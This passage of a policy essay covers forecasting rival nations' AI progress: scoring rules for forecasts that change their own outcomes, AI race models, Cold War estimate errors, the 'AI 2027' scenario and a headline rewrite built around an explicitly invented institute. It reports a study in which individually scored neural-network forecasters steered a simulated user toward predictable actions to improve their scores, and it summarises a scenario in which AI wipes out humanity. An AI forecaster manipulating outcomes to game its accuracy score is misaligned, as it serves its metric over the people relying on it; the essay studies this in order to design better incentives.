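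That gives an expert no reason to work hard, though, and the auditor has to know roughly what an honest forecast would have been. Nobody in Washington knew that for the Soviet missile force in 1960. Chan also can't say how to fine an algorithm.

A different scoring rule could work for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules make the best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast. But the reward for precision has to vary enormously with the probability, so a human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67 percent and a few cents near 50. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best report comes that close to a self-consistent forecast.

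Boeken and colleagues would score only the error and leave out the unpredictability. In the table, that makes the honest forecast best, with an error of zero against 0.014. But to separate the two parts, a scorer has to know how often the event happens after a given forecast, which takes at least two comparable cases and preferably many. The method would suit weather-like events that recur every week, but a rival government decides only once whether to start a national AGI programme.

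Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a way to steer the outcome, because only the forecast for the policy the government chooses can be tested. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a government wants an AI safety agreement with a rival, and talks have a 50 percent chance of producing one while sanctions have a 25 percent chance. If a forecaster reports both figures honestly, the government chooses talks and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives talks only a 20 percent chance, the government chooses sanctions, and the accurate 25 percent forecast earns a better expected score of about 0.19.

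The government could stop this by sometimes choosing a policy at random and, when scoring forecasts, giving extra weight to the results of policies it rarely chooses, though few governments would impose sanctions that way. It could instead pay forecasters according to how well the chosen policy turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. It would then have to state in numbers how much it values each outcome, and forecasters would be paid less for a bad result even if they had predicted it correctly.

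Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other, where each one's reward is their own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster who makes the event more predictable raises everyone's accuracy score equally, and so gains nothing by doing it.

In the 60 percent example, suppose the true chance moves four tenths of the way towards the average of two forecasts. If one forecaster honestly says 60 percent and the other exaggerates and says 80, the chance becomes 64 percent. The honest forecaster's expected score is 0.232 and the exaggerator's is 0.256. Lower scores are better, so the exaggerator loses the contest. The honest forecaster's score is also better than the 0.240 both would have had if neither had exaggerated.

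Hudson proves that, under fairly general conditions, only competition of this kind makes honest conditional forecasts the best strategy without requiring the government to put numbers on its preferences. In a test, small neural networks forecast eight possible outcomes of eight possible actions for a simulated user. Networks scored individually steered the user towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the action the user chose but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

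The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same things, but real agencies often have different sources. Even with much the same evidence on Soviet missiles in 1960, the CIA and the Air Force disagreed. A scoring rule will also do little if the forecaster's main reward comes from elsewhere. A better Brier score would not have outweighed the missiles and bombers that a high estimate could win the Air Force. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which would reduce this problem for AI companies but not for armed services.

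According to Sarma and colleagues, AI forecasting also lacks resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known), so nobody can yet judge how well calibrated its forecasters are.

### Central banks, climate, epidemics and elections

Central banks influence what they forecast more directly than almost anybody else, since they set the interest rates that affect inflation. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts in 2024 and stressed that they are conditional and not necessarily its rate-setters' best guess. They project inflation, growth and unemployment on the assumption that interest rates follow the path financial markets expect, the government keeps to its announced taxes and spending, and energy prices follow the futures markets.

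Publishing a forecast can change the assumption it rests on. The Herald explains that the report and the rate decision can shift market expectations, which makes the forecast "immediately out of date". The forecast is still valid as a statement about what would follow from the old expected rate path, but few people need that once the path has moved. Many other central banks publish their own interest rate forecasts, an option Bernanke discussed but did not formally recommend.

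Bernanke told the Bank of England to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios, and the bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. In April 2026, facing uncertainty over the Iran war, the bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest, energy prices followed the futures markets, households cut their spending, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of the year. The bank soon brought back the single forecast, and its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) includes both a central projection and scenarios.

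By September inflation had already reached 3.5 percent. In November the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) said that energy prices had continued to rise, and forecast inflation of around 5 percent by the middle of 2027. Energy prices did not do what the mild scenario assumed, so this doesn't make it a bad forecast. Anyone scoring a conditional forecast has to check whether the condition held before checking the result. A forecaster whose conditions never hold will never be proved wrong, so at least one condition should be likely to occur.

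Climate scientists also publish conditional forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a range of future temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios. These forecasts nearly meet Boeken and colleagues' requirement. A forecast can change emissions by persuading governments to act, but physics determines the temperature that results from a given level of emissions. AI forecasters lack this advantage because the people who will build the rival's models may read the forecast.

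Some epidemic forecasters avoid the problem by predicting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid-19 project whose forecasts covered periods too short for new health measures to change the numbers much. An AI forecaster could similarly predict the benchmark scores of models that companies have already trained but not yet released. But a forecast of next month's scores is little help to a government deciding whether to build a chip factory.

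Elections are harder, because a forecast acts on the voters themselves. In Chan's election model, a forecast close to certainty moves the true chance towards 50 percent, because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate has an 80 percent chance before anybody publishes, an honest forecast of 80 percent lowers it to 69. A forecast of about 73 percent would match the chance it produces. A forecaster who wanted the best Brier score would publish about 68 percent, which would lower the chance only to 76 and so disturb the election less than the honest forecast.

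Real effects may be smaller or go in the opposite direction. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, predicts that a forecast will defeat itself when the favoured side thinks it has already won or the trailing side rallies. It also concludes that existing research can't separate the effect of market prices from that of everything else voters and traders hear. An election forecaster who tried to correct for the reaction would therefore have to guess its size and possibly its direction.

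## What to publish, to whom and in what words

Anyone with a good estimate of a rival's AI still has to decide whether to publish it. Accurate information should calm a race by stopping countries from reacting to threats that don't exist, but two mathematical models suggest that it can also intensify one.

### When knowing the rival adds to the danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

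A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others will do.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, if each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's best safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A lower level would add needless risk, and a higher one would mean the laggard could gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

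Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6. With private information, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster, whatever the rival's capability. With public information, a rival at 0.4 is so far behind that the leader chooses full safety, and the risk falls to zero. A rival at 1.3 is only 0.3 behind, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent.

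Averaging over all possible pairs of teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends mostly on µ here. With private knowledge only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. With public knowledge, any leader with a close rival gambles.

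In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed this one assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by letting luck play a part. How much a lead matters depends on a number, m, which they call decisiveness. A state that leads by half a point wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10.

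With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At low m, a small lead guarantees little, so neither state gains much by cutting corners, even if the two are nearly level. When m is infinite, their model becomes the 2013 one. The 2013 formulas then give a risk of about 49 percent for both kinds of knowledge, so openness can add little danger even in a very decisive race.

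In the models, a close rival is more dangerous than a distant one. Their conclusions about openness differ because in the 2013 model even the smallest lead decides the race. A headline about a rival usually makes a claim about both how close the rival is and how much the lead matters. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" explicitly argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype of this kind can make states take more risks.

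Both models leave out what matters most about an assessment. They treat information as always true, whereas a published estimate may be wrong. They also fix the states' capabilities before the race begins, so no state builds more because of what a rival has read. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example and suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. That is plausible, but American leaders in 1958 had a definite figure that was false, so they did not simply lack information.

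People in a laboratory AI race behaved roughly as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that the 338 players' measured attitudes to risk did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference. Falling behind and the opponent's last move did matter, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If real developers react the same way, a report that a rival is skipping safety tests may do more harm than a report of its benchmark scores.

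### The costs of silence

Silence has often protected false estimates, even if these models might persuade an analyst to say nothing on finding that a rival is close. Because the U-2 photographs were secret, the Air Force's figures went almost unchallenged in public. In the autumn of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb programme for the Manhattan Project to deter, and he resigned. According to *Are you really in a race?*, officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling colleagues why. One reader of the essay objected that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information. If so, secrecy only partly explains why they stayed.

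Withholding assessments also leaves underestimates uncorrected. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority because he underestimated Soviet progress. After Sputnik he sped it up, and the United States launched its first satellite within four months. A sober, accurate forecast in 1956 might have caused less alarm than the surprise did.

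The most practical objection to silence is that somebody else will publish. Before the official testers published their more careful account of Kimi K3, commentators had already declared that China had caught up. How far an open-weight model lags is public knowledge anyway, so a careful institute that kept quiet would remove only the careful estimate.

The case for publishing is weaker when an analyst knows something nobody else can see, such as the score of a rival's secret model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to keep private knowledge secret when capability or enmity is high, but they add that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreements, harder to build. If such an estimate stays secret, the legislators who vote on the budget should at least see the same one as the president, which did not happen after the first U-2 flights.

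An author should also expect the rival to read whatever is published, and perhaps to draw an unintended conclusion. Another reader of *Are you really in a race?* mentions that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners wrote about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that countries so worried about these weapons must already have them.

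### What the author can control

In 1960 Thomas Gates switched from estimating how many missiles the Soviets could have to how many they would probably have. This looked like a trick partly because one kind of number replaced the other. An author who always prints both and labels each avoids that suspicion. The worst case is useful to a general deciding how to protect bombers, but it is misleading when a newspaper compares it with the home country's actual plans.

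Dissent should appear next to the main figure. The August 1960 estimate recorded disagreement in 36 footnotes, which didn't help members of Congress who heard only the Air Force's number. "Between 50 and 200, with the Army and Navy at the low end" is still short, and it is much harder to quote misleadingly than "200".

Most intelligence estimates describe only the foreign side. From 1973 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran for four decades, compared American and Soviet forces and studied how each side reacted to the other over many years. A net assessment of AI would set Chinese results beside the chips that Washington withholds and the models that American companies release, and would include an estimate of how Beijing might respond to the next American move. Cold War estimators almost never considered how Moscow might respond to American moves. Marshall wanted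 to find American programmes that would push Moscow into expensive responses, but a reader could use the same analysis either to provoke a rival or to avoid provoking it.

Authors can also say what they stand to gain. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, points out that defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from raising the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race to superintelligence. He is almost as suspicious of AI companies that ask for safety rules, since rules may keep out smaller competitors. A declaration of interests is therefore useful with reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones. Readers can use it to decide which errors to look for, though it doesn't show whether the author has made them.

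An estimate should come with a date when its author will review it. An estimate of how many months a model lags can go out of date within weeks, as the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

When an estimate proves wrong, the correction has to reach the people who read the original. The CIA cut its bomber figures in 1956 without explanation, and the argument continued. The wording matters too. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, Gilpatric told the world in a speech that the United States was far ahead. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Moscow took the speech as Kennedy's answer and as a deliberate humiliation. Gilpatric's figures were accurate, but he presented them as a warning. Moscow might have reacted differently to a plain admission that earlier American estimates had been too high.

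### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 a small American forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a story about how AI might develop over the next few years. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, an oversight committee slows the work down and people keep control.

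The group behind *AI 2027* spent nearly a year on hundreds of predictions, then brought in Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, to work them into a story. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, told The Star that they wanted people to find the predictions engaging (*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025). In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they were mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". They wanted the opposite, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

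Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* page in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

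Critics thought this reaction was predictable. One, writing as SE Gyges, argued that whatever its authors intended, most readers took "AI 2027" as a recommendation and as a warning about China, because the thriller plot distracted them from the part about safety. In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a defender quoted the authors' note and pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety. Gyges replied that someone who leaves a company over one serious disagreement probably still shares most of its assumptions.

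The plot also supported the defender's case, since racing kills everybody in the story. But in the ending where the Americans slow down, China does not pause with them. A reader with Vance's question would find his fear confirmed. Vance may well have held that view before he read the story, so the interview shows how an influential reader could interpret it, but not that it changed his mind.

There is less reason to think that "AI 2027" influenced the Chinese government. In the story, the government begins pooling its AI companies' computing power in one zone in 2026, and sends 80 percent of new chips there. In April 2026 Kyle Chan was still telling Congress that Chinese policymakers wanted AI for other purposes. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that one article on mainstream Chinese platforms printed the timeline with every reference to China removed. Whether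 the author, an editor or an official made the cuts is unknown. Chinese officials could read the original.

The group answered many of its critics in public. Several thought it had underrated China's chances, and it responded with another article, "Why America Wins". It offered bets to sceptics, and one critic bet that AI would not reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.

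AI 2027 was slow to fix a confusion caused by its title. The year 2027 was roughly the authors' most likely date for AGI, but their median dates, which they thought as likely to be too early as too late, ran from 2028 to 2035. They explained this in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword. The gap between the two kinds of date comes partly from shocks. The group's examples are a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. None belongs in the most likely story, but if the three are independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will happen. A story made only of likely events can therefore be unlikely as a whole, and readers of a vivid scenario can't see this unless the author tells them at the start.

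### Checking that there is a race

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) advises experts to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint of their own. It suggests looking for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending. It defines a sprint by the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, which for the United States in 2022 meant about $84 billion a year. Spending alone is no longer a good test, because big technology companies' forecast commercial investment for 2026 is nearly eight times that sum, and a Chinese analyst applying Belfield's threshold would conclude that Washington was already sprinting.

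People who favour racing often reason that going faster is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so the rival's choice is not fixed. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, applies this point to the congressional commission that in 2024 called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. He reports the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence of a Chinese project, and argues that following its advice could start the race it claimed to be answering.

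Christian Ruhl, one of Belfield's readers, reasonably objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. Ruhl argued that the fears of 1939 could have been correct, that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, and that doubt isn't obviously the right response to that much uncertainty. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but replied that better information would still have been valuable and that the build-ups continued after the facts were known.

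Another reader objected that Belfield had drawn general lessons from two cases that both supported him, and had only briefly mentioned cases in which governments underestimated a rival. Belfield said he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale, and conceded that it could not show whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals. The concession matters because nearly all of Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts were too low. Belfield's advice still holds, because checking whether there is a race also protects a government that is wrongly relaxed.

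*Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, which Ruhl and Belfield later wrote together, borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit a country's actual security situation. Whether a build-up suits that situation is a better standard than whether the rival is racing, since a country may have good reasons to build without a race or to hold back during one.

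### Rewriting a headline

In December 2026 an editor could have written "China three months behind" and cited Raschka's calculation. The version below keeps his figure and uses real measurements, but the institute, its judgements and its probabilities are invented.

> **Chinese AI model three months behind on general tests, further behind in hacking**
>
> On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had first reached 93 days earlier. On simulated hacking exercises it did about as well as an American model released some five months before it. These figures leave out unreleased models on both sides. The institute thinks the gap between the two countries' best public models is probably three to seven months. In the worst case, an unreleased Chinese model already equals the best public American one, but the institute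 has seen no evidence of this. Two of its seven analysts think the range is too low, because Kimi may have learned from an American model's answers. If Washington allows large sales of H200 chips to China, the institute sees a 50 percent chance that the gap on the general tests will be under two months at the end of 2027. If it doesn't, the chance is 30 percent. A large new Chinese spending programme would raise both figures. The scores do not show that a lead of a few months would be decisive or that Beijing is racing to build AGI, and several specialists on its policy think it isn't. A chipmaker that would profit from looser American chip controls pays for a fifth of the institute's work. The institute will review this estimate on 1 March 2027 and send any correction to everyone who received it.

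This is about 250 words long, but most people will see only the headline. Newspapers will shorten that too, so the headline itself has to include the limits. If an editor cuts everything after the comma, "Chinese AI model three months behind on general tests" is still true. The rewrite can't remove the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified, because readers still learn that the rival is close. But it doesn't tell them that the race is decisive or that Beijing has entered it.
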